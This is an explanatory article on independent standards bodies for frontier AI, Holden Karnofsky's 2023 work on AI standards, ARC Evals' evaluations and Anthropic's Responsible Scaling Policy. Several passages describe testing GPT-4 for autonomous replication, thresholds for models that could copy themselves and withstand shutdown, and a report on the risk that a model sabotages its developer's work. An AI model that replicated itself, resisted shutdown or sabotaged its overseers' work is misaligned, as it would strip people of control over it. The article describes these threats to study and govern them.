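# Third-party standards organisations for frontier AI, and Holden Karnofsky's possible role in founding one

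## What is a third-party standards organisation?

A third-party standards organisation for frontier AI is a body outside the companies that build the most capable AI models. It writes safety requirements for those companies, checks whether they meet them, or does both. Other industries have long had such bodies. One of the best known, Underwriters Laboratories in the United States, dates from 1894 and became known for its work on electrical goods. In AI the idea is recent. Holden Karnofsky took leave from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in March 2023 to explore safety standards for AI, and said he might join or start an organisation to do this work. By autumn 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a standards body of their own.

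### The vocabulary

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Definitions vary. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. A model can qualify before anyone knows whether it is dangerous, which matters because many of the paper's proposed precautions apply at that stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, instead counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. A one-year lag is easier to establish than a potential for catastrophe, but a model can stop meeting this definition as newer models improve, even if its own abilities haven't changed.

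The *developer* is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model counts as a developer only if it substantially extends what the model can do.

A *standard* is a written requirement against which someone can check a model or a company. An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as how often it completes a hacking exercise, but does not by itself pass or fail anyone. *Conformity assessment* (2020), part of the vocabulary that the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, maintain for every industry, defines an *audit* as gathering information about something and judging objectively how far it meets stated requirements, which must exist before the audit begins. By this definition, a field without standards can have evaluations but no audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the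 word a little more broadly, to include verifying the developer's own safety claims. Its auditors would see non-public information, and their findings would carry one of four assurance levels, depending on how much they had taken on trust.

*Certification* is a formal statement by a third party that a product or company meets a standard. *Accreditation* is a formal statement by an authoritative body that a laboratory or auditor is competent, impartial and consistent. ISO/IEC reserve "certification" for third parties and call a maker's statement about its own product a "declaration".

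In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the *first party* provides the thing being assessed, a *second party* has a user's interest in it, as a purchaser does, and a *third party* is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. An outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control still counts as the first party. Regulators who protect consumers count as second parties because they represent users. Writers on AI use "third party" more loosely, usually for any body that is neither the developer nor the developer's customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts the British and American governments' AI testing institutes as third parties, and credits them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

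The argument for a third party is that a developer can see everything about its model, but its assessments are less credible because it also wants to release the model. Managers may press a safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early. An outsider doesn't have that motive but usually has far less access. Most proposed schemes are meant to give the outsider enough access while keeping it independent.

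### Four jobs and a toaster oven

Holding anyone to a standard requires writing the rule, testing against it, judging whether the results satisfy it, and imposing a consequence if they do not. "Standards organisation" can mean a body that does any of these jobs, which causes confusion in discussions of AI because the jobs need different skills and very different powers. A committee of experts that can write a rule, for example, cannot stop a company from breaking it.

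UL Standards & Engagement, one of the successors of Underwriters Laboratories, writes safety standards for products such as household appliances. Its standard for toaster ovens sold in the United States is UL 1026. According to UL's public summary, *Household Electric Cooking and Food Serving Appliances*, the standard requires toaster ovens to have protection against overheating and pressure cookers to withstand five times their maximum design pressure. Under the procedure in UL Standards & Engagement's *Safety Standards*, anyone may propose a new standard or a change to an old one. A technical committee that includes manufacturers, regulators and consumers then votes over one to two months. Other interested people may comment but not vote. If there are negative votes or comments, committee members look at the replies and revisions and may change their votes before publication.

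The manufacturer can have the product tested by UL Solutions, another successor of the old organisation, or a competitor such as Intertek or CSA, since any recognised laboratory may test to a UL standard. At UL Solutions, engineers test and inspect the product. If it complies, the company authorises the manufacturer to put the UL mark on it, in some cases only after an inspector has seen the first production run. Inspectors then return, usually at least four times a year for electrical appliances and normally unannounced, according to UL Solutions' guide for manufacturers, *FUStart* (2023). They check that the ovens coming off the line are the same as the one that passed in the laboratory, according to UL Solutions' *Follow-Up Services*.

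Engineers judge whether the sample meets UL 1026, and a field engineer later judges whether the factory's ovens still do. If the field engineer finds, for example, a cheaper thermostat than the one in the file, he or she issues a notice. The manufacturer can then correct the ovens, remove the mark from them or scrap them. UL Solutions warns its customers that leaving a notice unresolved may interrupt their permission to use the mark.

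Losing a UL mark matters mostly because of pressures from outside UL, some of them legal. UL standards are voluntary until a legislature, code or agency adopts them. Reese's Law, named after a child who died after swallowing a battery, made a UL standard compulsory for products that contain button or coin batteries. In American workplaces, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal agency, requires approval by a recognised laboratory for many kinds of electrical equipment, and can penalise employers who use equipment without it.

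According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency recognises testing laboratories, which amounts to accreditation, and audits them regularly. A laboratory must be completely independent of the companies that make the products and the employers that use them. OSHA does not write the test standards or test the products, and it has no authority over manufacturers. Manufacturers submit to testing anyway because many of their customers are employers who need approved equipment. For household goods, the pressure can be commercial. Tameson's *Why Is UL Certification Important?* reports that retailers, distributors and insurance companies often insist on certification, though it is a vendor's guide and so thin evidence of how common the practice is.

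The division of labour has flaws. UL split into three organisations in 2022, one each for research, standards and testing, but the body that writes the standards still controls most of the votes in the testing company, UL Solutions. That company also depends on fees from the firms it assesses. In its annual report for 2025, it attributed about 28 per cent of its revenue to certification testing and another 33 per cent to the continuing services, including mandatory inspections, that customers need to keep the mark. These fees give UL Solutions a reason to be lenient. OSHA's audits are one restraint. Another is that the mark would soon lose its value to customers if the company gave it to anyone who paid.

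### The form of an AI safety standard

UL 1026 applies to every toaster oven, but proposed AI standards more often apply only to some models. Such a standard has a *triggering condition*, which identifies the models dangerous enough to need special care, and *obligations*, which the developers of those models must meet.

The trigger may be a *capability threshold*, meaning a level of dangerous ability that evaluations can detect, or a substitute that is easier to measure, such as the amount of computation used in training. Anderljung and colleagues suggested computation as a first way of picking out models for attention, and mentioned a figure of 10^26 arithmetic operations, which they thought might exceed any training run up to 2023. A developer can work out how much computation a training run will use before it starts, when there is no model to evaluate. But Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged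 that better data or algorithms can produce the same ability with less computation, so a rule based only on computation would miss some dangerous models.

A capability threshold measures the danger more directly, but its drafters have to decide what "capable" means. A chatbot that refuses to discuss pathogens may still contain the knowledge, which someone could get out by stealing a copy of the model or finding the right phrasing. A careful standard would therefore define capability as what a determined person with a stated budget could extract from the model.

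Obligations either require the developer to do something or forbid it from doing something until a condition holds. The second kind is easier to enforce because delay costs the developer money, which gives it a strong reason to quickly produce evidence that the condition holds.

Suppose a standard contains the following rule, with invented numbers. People with no training in biology try to answer a fixed set of expert laboratory questions, using the model with its refusals switched off. If they can answer half, the developer may not release the model until a third party has confirmed that its safeguards block at least 99 per cent of a set of dangerous requests, and that its weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to copy) are protected by stated security controls.

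A committee of biologists, security specialists, engineers from AI developers and government officials might write such a rule. Most of the work would go into dull details, such as how many hours the novices get, whether they may search the web, and who keeps the questions secret so that no developer trains a model on them.

An outside evaluator then receives the unreleased model and runs the test. The novices answer 61 per cent of the questions, which is over the threshold. This means only that the obligations now apply, so the evaluator tests the safeguards next by sending 1,000 dangerous requests to the version that the developer intends to release. Thirty get through. The evaluator also checks the security controls and finds them in order.

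The rule allows ten failures in a thousand. The developer protests that 12 of the 30 failed answers contained nothing beyond a school textbook. If the certifying body accepts the protest in full, 18 failures remain and the developer still gets no certificate. If the developer had disputed 21 answers and won on all of them, nine failures would have remained and the model would have passed. In a case like that, the release depends on the ruling as much as on the test, so it matters who makes the ruling and who pays them.

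The certifying body can withhold its certificate, but to keep the model off the market it needs help from a law, a contract, customers and insurers who reject uncertified models, or the developer's membership of an industry body that can discipline its members, as FINRA, the self-regulator of American brokers, can. Without any of these, the developer can still release the model. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, expected voluntary certification to fall short for similar reasons, and wanted governments to consider penalties or licences. The appliance trade gives their view some support, though the legal requirement need not apply to the manufacturer, since OSHA's applies to the employer who uses the equipment.

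If the developer repairs its filters and only six of a thousand new requests get through, it receives a certificate for that model with those filters. Here the comparison with a toaster oven begins to fail. A frontier product may change from month to month as the developer retrains the model and connects it to new tools. People also discover some of its abilities only after it exists. Users found, for instance, that language models solve more problems when told to reason step by step. The developer also knows far more about the model than an inspector can learn by using it. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that a single check before release goes out of date quickly, and recommends assessment that continues for as long as the system is in use.

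UL has run into a similar difficulty. On 31 October 2025, UL Solutions published UL 3115, a set of safety criteria for products that contain AI, a broader and mostly less risky class than frontier models. Because these systems change over time, the company stresses monitoring and recertification. However, its AI assessments have so far involved no physical testing. According to UL Solutions, its staff review documents supplied by the customer.

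## What did Holden Karnofsky set out to do in 2023, and did he found a standards organisation?

Holden Karnofsky turned to AI standards at the start of 2023 but, as far as the public record shows, never founded a standards organisation. He advised a small testing group that was considering whether to become one, and helped develop the idea that AI companies should publish their own safety rules. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, where he works on its safety rules.

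Karnofsky came to the subject as a funder. In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and he later co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy credits him with raising its grants from a few million dollars a year to many hundreds of millions. He does not claim to be an AI expert. In Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), an interview for a podcast whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy, he described his job as working out whom to listen to, and said he had taken the substance of his views from Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and others, many of them technical researchers.

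### The announcement

On 23 February 2023 Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, announced that he would take leave from 8 March to work directly on AI safety. The leave would last about three months, perhaps longer. He had a few possible projects in mind and planned to explore standards first. By standards he meant documented expectations that AI companies would not build or deploy systems that posed too much risk to the world, with a systematic programme of evaluations to judge the risk. The companies would enforce these expectations on themselves at first, and governments might take over later.

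Karnofsky wrote that some companies had already shown interest. He wanted to help the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano ran, and others draft standards that would protect the public and still be practical enough for the major developers to sign.

He added that he would "join or start another organization" if he ended up working on AI safety full time. This fell well short of a promise to found a standards body, though people who expected him to found one could cite it. He had not yet decided to go full time, and if he did, he might join someone else's organisation or start one to pursue a different project on his list.

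Still, the expectation had some basis. Karnofsky gave two reasons for the leave. The first was that he had always hoped to build several organisations rather than run one indefinitely. He had already handed GiveWell over to Elie Hassenfeld, and he and his colleagues had discussed since 2018 how Open Philanthropy might run without him. Alexander Berger, the other chief executive, would now run it alone. The second was that he thought AI capable of transforming the world might arrive within the decade. He put the chance at no more than 50%, but that was still high enough to worry him.

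### How a weak standard was supposed to help

Karnofsky set out his reasoning in a 2023 essay, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. Misaligned AI is AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. He preferred the word "playbook" to "plan" because he did not think avoiding a catastrophe required a fixed series of unlikely successes. He looked for measures that would help a little if they partly worked and a lot if they fully worked, even if everything else went badly. The four he proposed were research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. He thought people worried about AI catastrophes were neglecting standards and information security.

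Karnofsky's example of a small success begins with someone writing what he called a very hacky, imperfect and voluntary standard. It would apply to any model that can replicate autonomously, meaning that, with access to its own weights, the model could plausibly make thousands of copies of itself with tens of millions of dollars at their disposal, and withstand an attempt by a few private companies to shut it down. The developer of such a model may not deploy it, or train a significantly larger one, without strong assurances that the model is secure against theft and aligned. For security, reputable outsiders must try to break into the developer's systems to test whether the model could be stolen. For alignment, the developer must explain publicly why it believes the model is aligned, address the main reasons for doubt, and invite comments.

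Several leading companies then announce that they will follow the standard. Some may mean it, while others may want good publicity or expect regulation anyway and hope to shape it. Not signing then begins to look odd, and holdouts have more trouble attracting staff and customers.

Karnofsky acknowledged that this standard would not be strict. A developer could pick a lenient auditor or follow the letter of the rule while violating its spirit, and a developer that abandoned the standard would only have to disclose it. He also did not require a third party to decide whether a model had crossed the line. An auditor could decide, but so could the developer, either with an auditor checking its tests or with no safeguard except the risk that an employee would expose false results.

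He still expected even a weak standard to help by making it more awkward for a company to release a model that nobody could show to be safe. The company would risk bad press and unhappy employees, so its managers might make do with less capable models for a while and put more effort into alignment. Anyone inside or outside the companies who found an attractive way to make models safe could expect to make a lot of money.

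The model for this chain of events was a campaign for cage-free eggs. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy had asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Ten protesters might be enough to get a pledge, he said, and once some companies had given in, others quickly followed. He put compliance at perhaps half or somewhat more, and considered the campaign the most successful programme Open Philanthropy had run.

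By Karnofsky's account, the campaign worked only because the changes were cheap for the companies. It is doubtful how far this carries over to AI. Publishing test results may be cheap, but a frontier developer barred from deploying a model or training its successor could lose its place among the leaders. Compliance is also harder to check. An inspector can visit a farm to see whether hens live in cages, but in 2023 nobody had a settled way to test whether a model could survive on its own.

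The large-success scenario in the *Playbook* starts with the same few companies. Their voluntary efforts create work for people who write standards, design evaluations and carry out audits. When a government decides to regulate AI, it hires these people and copies their frameworks, because Karnofsky's impression is that governments generally prefer to copy what already works. The rules then become harder to evade, perhaps because officially authorised auditors have wide discretion to declare a system unsafe. Finally, the United States or another government imposes the standards on other countries through threats of sanctions, cyberattacks or even more drastic means. Building a dangerous AI would still be possible, but it would be difficult and risky, which would slow everyone down and push more money into alignment.

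Most of the benefit therefore depends on governments, and the essay's evidence of how they behave is an impression rather than a study. By July 2025 Karnofsky had some support for it. He told 80,000 Hours that most AI regulation then passed or in prospect borrowed heavily from the companies' voluntary policies, though he also called the regulatory environment very disappointing. The international step is the most speculative. Karnofsky argued that people wrongly dismissed it because they thought only of treaties, when the United States had often imposed its wishes on other countries without one. But a government would have to care a great deal about the standard to risk a conflict over it.

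### Gaming the standard, and slowing only the careful

Karnofsky expected readers to object that companies would game any realistic standard. He largely agreed but replied that rules can change behaviour a lot even when people find ways around them. The reply is reasonable, though the change may not be the one intended, since a company could respond by looking for a lenient auditor.

He was more worried that standards would slow down the cautious and law-abiding companies while less cautious ones overtook them, which he called a serious risk in the *Playbook*. He hoped that the less cautious companies would struggle to get the best staff and customers, and that this would slow them too or persuade them to adopt standards of their own, perhaps weaker ones. Regulation might eventually bind the rest.

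Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 2023 interview, raised the concern that the least worried company might run ahead. He said that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all claimed to worry about extreme risks, but Meta seemed to have a different attitude. Karnofsky answered that the standard could include an exception. According to Wiblin and Harris, he suggested that a developer might go ahead with a dangerous model if it could show either that the model was safe or that someone else was about to build a similar one.

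The effect of the exception depends on how close the competitor must be before it applies. Suppose a company that has signed the standard finishes a dangerous model in March and cannot yet make it safe, and a careless rival will release an equally dangerous one in September. If the exception applies only once the rival has caught up, the company waits until September. It loses its lead, but the public is no worse off than it would have been with the rival alone. If the rival only has to be close, the company may release its model in May, exposing the public to the danger four months sooner. Karnofsky acknowledged that the looser version might cause a little acceleration of this kind, but he left open which was better, since the stricter one slows careful companies down more.

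Wiblin objected that the most reckless company could then lead everyone else "down the garden path". Karnofsky asked what the alternative was. This is a good answer to someone who thinks standards make matters worse, because a reckless company would also set the pace without them. But a voluntary standard with such an exception cannot keep dangerous models off the market for long if even one capable competitor refuses to sign.

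Karnofsky put a lot of weight on how standards would affect companies' incentives. He compared AI companies with large drug companies, which have become very good at running clinical trials and documenting safety because the American drug regulator, the FDA, won't approve their products otherwise. If an AI company had to pass safety tests before it could sell a model, it would have a strong commercial reason to learn how to pass them. He thought this would hold to some extent even if the leading companies followed a standard for a few years, nobody else joined, and they had to drop it. He attached the condition that the tests really detect danger, since a company with a strong incentive to pass a bad test will also get good at passing it.

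### The group he advised

Karnofsky spent part of 2023 advising ARC Evals, a project within ARC that later became METR. Elizabeth Barnes ran it with a small team of employees and contractors, and its early website listed two advisers, Christiano and Karnofsky. At the time, ARC Evals was working with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models for autonomous replication, the trigger in Karnofsky's example.

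The testers gave a model a task, such as installing the best available open-source language model on a server, and repeatedly asked it for its next action. The model could run code on a remote machine and control a web browser. If an action was safe and legal, the testers carried it out and returned the result. If it might cause harm, they simulated the result. When a model tried to send someone an email, the message went to a researcher, who wrote back. The group tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and concluded that as far as it could tell, GPT-4 could not replicate in the wild. The group had not yet done all the work it wanted to, in particular giving the model extra training for the tasks.

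A standards organisation would have had to do more than this testing, and ARC Evals was considering doing so. The group wrote that it might one day propose voluntary standards and certify companies that followed them and showed a commitment to making sure their systems were safe before building or deploying them. Under such standards, a model that could replicate might need good protection against theft, close monitoring so that people would notice unintended actions quickly, and evidence that it consistently did what its users and developers intended. One small group would then have written the rules, run the tests and issued the certificates, jobs that UL now divides between separate organisations. But the group also said that it was not sure whether it would establish standards, and that it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative.

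Barnes envisaged much the same route to regulation as Karnofsky. In 2023 she described drawing up a very good set of standards before governments became heavily involved, getting some friendly companies to sign, and then asking for the standards to become compulsory. Officials might be glad to use work others had already done. She also saw a problem with the tests any such standard would need. Staff often had to decide whether a model had really completed a task, or make up a plausible response from the outside world, so an auditor's opinion of the company could affect the result.

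Karnofsky told Wiblin that the group already had the intellectual talent to design evaluations. He hoped to help it stay on track and to help build and run an organisation, since it was all quite new. ARC Evals is the closest thing to a standards organisation that he is known to have helped build, and it already had a leader when he arrived.

### What he had concluded by July

By the time Wiblin and Harris published their interview on 31 July 2023, Karnofsky had spent several months on the problem and found it harder than he expected. He called standards and monitoring the least developed of his four measures.

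The first difficulty was for outside auditors, who would have to determine whether a model had dangerous capabilities. The answer could change with the wording of a prompt or a new tool connected to the model, so a good auditor had to be skilled at working with that particular model. The developer's staff also could not easily share all the model's versions and features at once.

A second difficulty was with the rule he had used as his example. Under the draft standards he had in mind, a developer whose model showed early signs of danger was not to build a bigger one. But "bigger" was hard to define. A developer can improve a model without making it larger, through more efficient algorithms, better tools, the ability to take in longer texts, further training for a special purpose or better instructions. Any of these might make the model more dangerous. A standard would have to specify how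 much improvement of which kind required a new test, and Karnofsky did not know how to write that down.

Karnofsky concluded that the field was not ready for a standard that told companies exactly what to do, as farm animal welfare standards do. He thought it might be better to begin by asking each company to outline its own proposals. A company would say which tests it ran and when, and how it could be confident it would know when a model had become too dangerous to keep scaling up.

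This was a sensible response to the difficulties he described, since the people who knew most about the models would write the first drafts. But a developer that writes its own rules can let its wish to release the model influence them. Karnofsky presented the idea as a starting point and still expected standards to lead to regulation. For the time being, though, it left an independent standards organisation with much less to do.

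### His conflict of interest

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, president and co-founder of Anthropic, who previously worked at OpenAI. In 2023 she owned shares in both companies. He disclosed this in the *Playbook* and several times in the interview with Wiblin.

The disclosure did not satisfy one reader of Karnofsky's leave announcement, who asked how he would handle the conflict of interest and be open about it. The reader recalled that Open Philanthropy had decided in 2017, under his leadership, to stop publishing most disclosures of personal relationships, and that he had joined OpenAI's board as part of a deal that involved recommending a $30 million grant to the company. The reader also worried that AI companies could easily produce self-regulation meant mainly to look helpful and so keep governments away, and that someone with a conflict of interest might help them do this through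 bias and self-deception.

Karnofsky replied that his wife had pledged to donate 80 per cent of her Anthropic shares, though the pledge was not legally binding and did not cover her OpenAI shares. He regularly mentioned this conflict of interest at the start of meetings if he thought someone might not know about it, and he would also discuss it before taking any formal role. He wrote that he might only give advice on standards, without formal powers, or might decide that he could not work in the area at all. He added that much of the advice on standards would come from employees of AI companies, whose conflict was more direct than his, and he did not think anyone could exclude them.

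That last point is fair for discussions, where others can weigh an argument on its merits, but not for the head of a body that certifies companies. The head has to rule on close cases using confidential information, so outsiders have to rely on that person's impartiality. If Karnofsky had led an AI certifier, a pass for Anthropic would have looked like a favour to his family, and OpenAI or Google could have blamed the same family tie if they failed, even if every ruling was correct.

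When someone raised the issue again in 2024, Karnofsky acknowledged that selling his shares would not have solved the problem. His wife did not plan to give up all of hers, partly because they carried important voting rights, and in any case he could not claim to be impartial about a company while married to its president. He did not expect to reassure everyone, but added that the policies he favoured would probably lower the value of the shares if they had any effect, and that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him.

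The sums have since grown. In July 2025 Wiblin suggested that the family's stake was worth tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, from early 2026, cites a Forbes estimate that each co-founder held roughly 1.8 per cent of Anthropic, which comes to about $6.8 billion at the company's $380 billion valuation. A co-founder who gave away the pledged 80 per cent would still have about $1.4 billion. Karnofsky has said that he does not care about money and that people should not take his word for it.

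### What he did next

Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023, then stayed on and continued his work on AI risk, with little involvement in grants. That year he worked with Christiano and METR on something that companies might adopt. He later told 80,000 Hours they had noticed that AI companies wanted to appear responsible and might make voluntary commitments to show it. The result was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company states what protections it will have if its models reach a given level of dangerous ability. This is close to the proposal he had described in the July interview. The companies write the policies, and METR helped develop and promote the idea.

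In 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy, while remaining on its board, to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. He explained that people were still unsure whether he influenced Open Philanthropy's grants, which was a particular problem given his marriage. At Carnegie he studied which AI abilities could raise the risk of a global catastrophe, how to spot early signs of them, and what protections they would require. Anyone drafting a standard would have to answer these questions, but he wrote about them without authority over any company. He hoped to reach people outside the circles already worried about AI, and he repeated that voluntary commitments would not be enough without regulation.

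He joined Anthropic in January 2025 as a member of technical staff, a title nearly everyone there has, and reported to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Joining the company made him part of what ISO/IEC calls the first party. Much of his work was on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, including what its next version might look like. The Berkman Klein Center's short biography, *Holden Karnofsky*, lists designing that policy as his main task.

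Karnofsky has no known role in the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning in September 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), the companies had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about leading it.

### Why no organisation followed

Karnofsky does not seem to have explained publicly why he did not start a standards organisation, so any answer is an inference. The closest he has come is explaining why he joined Anthropic. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that non-profits have less access to advanced models than companies do, and that much of what they offer instead is neutrality. He said he could not offer that because people would not see him as neutral, "and rightly so". He was talking about non-profits in general, but the point applies even more strongly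 to a body that judges AI companies.

But his marriage can't be the whole explanation. He knew about the conflict in February 2023, when he still thought he might start something, and it would not have stopped him from helping someone else found a standards body and then stepping back. His opinion of the task changed during his leave. By the end of July he thought that prescriptive standards were premature and that companies should make the first proposals, and ARC Evals was already doing the testing. The timing gives this second explanation some support, since he also stopped helping to run Open Philanthropy in July and would have been free to build something new.

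## What happened when AI companies wrote their own standards?

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023, seven weeks after Karnofsky publicly suggested that companies should begin by outlining their own rules. It was the first *frontier safety policy*, a document in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for and which safeguards it will have in place if it finds them. Other companies followed, and legislators borrowed the idea. But in February 2026, Karnofsky led a rewrite of the RSP that withdrew Anthropic's promise to stop if its safeguards were not ready.

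### The outline and the first policy

Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for advice on the policy. A week later ARC Evals, now METR, described the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), crediting Christiano with much of the content and Karnofsky with help on framing and language. In the group's view, a developer should state which test results would show that it is unsafe to keep building more capable models, and which protections would contain the danger. It should describe how it will catch early warning signs, and say whether it is prepared to pause if a model becomes dangerous before the protections are ready. It should also let outsiders check that it is following the policy, and not change the policy hastily or in secret.

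Karnofsky later called rules of this kind if-then commitments. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he argued that people could accept them without agreeing on whether a catastrophe was near. A second Carnegie paper, Karnofsky (2024), gives their general form: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If necessary, the developer delays the model until the mitigations are ready.

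ARC Evals uses biological weapons as an example. The risk is that a language model could give a would-be terrorist the laboratory expertise that now takes years to acquire. The threshold is a strong ability to help develop such weapons, for example by walking someone through the protocols in detail. A developer whose model crosses it must prevent users from getting this help from the model and thieves from stealing the weights.

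Without the protection against misuse, the developer may not deploy the model, even to its own staff. Without the security, the developer must protect the weights as well as it can and stop building models with this ability until its security is good enough. With both safeguards in place, it may deploy the model and build more like it, which matters because the same knowledge of biology is useful in medicine.

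In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) organised such commitments by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale loosely modelled on the American government's biosafety levels. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks related to replicating itself. Anthropic would need security that terrorists and criminals were unlikely to defeat before it trained such a model, and could deploy the model only if world-class experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

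Anthropic would test a model whenever its *effective compute* had quadrupled, and every three months to catch later improvements. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation that training would have needed without better methods. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model's effective compute would still have to grow sixfold for it to become dangerous. If a model just missed the warning level at 100 units, the danger would begin at about 600, and the next test would come at 400, in time to stop.

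Anthropic promised to pause training if the warning came before the security was ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It would make an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic added in a footnote that a competitor's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too.

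### Who signed, and what governments copied

In the *Playbook*, Karnofsky had hoped that leading companies would sign up, others would follow and governments would copy the framework. A company would also have to stop if it could not show that its model was safe.

OpenAI adopted a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. In September 2024, the Carnegie paper described all three companies' documents as relatively detailed. However, a critic noted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Google DeepMind had a framework but no publicly known concrete policies.

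The wider industry only partly followed. Under commitments connected with the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies agreed to write policies of this kind, and sixteen said they would have them by the next summit, in France in 2025. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, counted twelve companies with frameworks, including Anthropic. At least four of the sixteen therefore still had none a year after the deadline. Twelve is still a good result for an idea that one small testing group and one developer had promoted, though joining was easy because each company chose its own terms.

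Governments copied the framework too. Williams and Freund trace its influence in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, whose code of practice fills in the details. But legislators adopted only the requirement to have a policy, not the strict content that ARC Evals had hoped for. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post defending Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, Karnofsky said that no government had come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause.

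ARC Evals had expected outsiders to demand more than developers had imposed on themselves. In Karnofsky's experience, policymakers cared enormously about what companies could do without slowing down, so it was much easier to require something that companies already did. He had hoped that regulation would require at least what companies did voluntarily. If his account is right, voluntary practice has instead tended to limit what regulation requires, and a company that weakens its own policy may also reduce what legislators are willing to ask of its competitors.

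### When Anthropic could not be sure

In May 2025 Anthropic decided it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. It therefore applied its ASL-3 protections, including *classifiers*, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers.

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the RSP. The work involved much of the company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and keep their running costs low, while others dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and with partners who sold access to the models. People with other priorities had to help, and the policy gave them a reason to. This is an insider's judgement, and there is no way to test what would have happened without the policy.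 Karnofsky also doubts whether the result was worth all the effort, which makes his judgement a little more credible.

The next level was harder, because people inside and outside the company generally understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its most capable models against theft by governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years.

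By then the company was already struggling to tell whether its models had crossed its thresholds. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the company determined on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but found this increasingly hard to rule out and its assessments more subjective than it would have liked. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Two weeks later it replaced the policy, including that threshold. Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change a year earlier, so Opus 4.6 can't have been the original reason for it, though the timing looks bad.

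### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company dropped this commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It cited the risk Karnofsky had raised in the *Playbook*, that less careful companies would overtake one that paused. Anthropic thought the careful company would then also lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

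The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises unconditionally to maintain its ASL-3 protections. It has moved security that could resist the strongest attackers to its recommendations for the industry, along with the requirement that a developer make a strong argument for the safety of its most capable models.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong safety case or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such a case, it will wait until it can too. The policy does not require it to wait in the situation Wiblin raised in 2023, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. That may well be the usual state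 of the industry.

Two new documents replace the old commitment. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals for security, alignment and other safety work, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. By April 2026 the company had reported meeting two of them. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security, which is much easier than making them succeed. Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

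Every three to six months, Anthropic must produce a *risk report* covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It must assess the overall danger and explain why the benefits justify it. The company may now argue partly that competitors are creating similar risks, a justification it refused to use in 2023, but it must then describe those competitors and say what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the public's interest in the company, must approve the report.

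Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant frontier developers and decided whether their safety arguments were adequate. It adds that, until then, standards organisations and auditors might do some of this on a voluntary basis.

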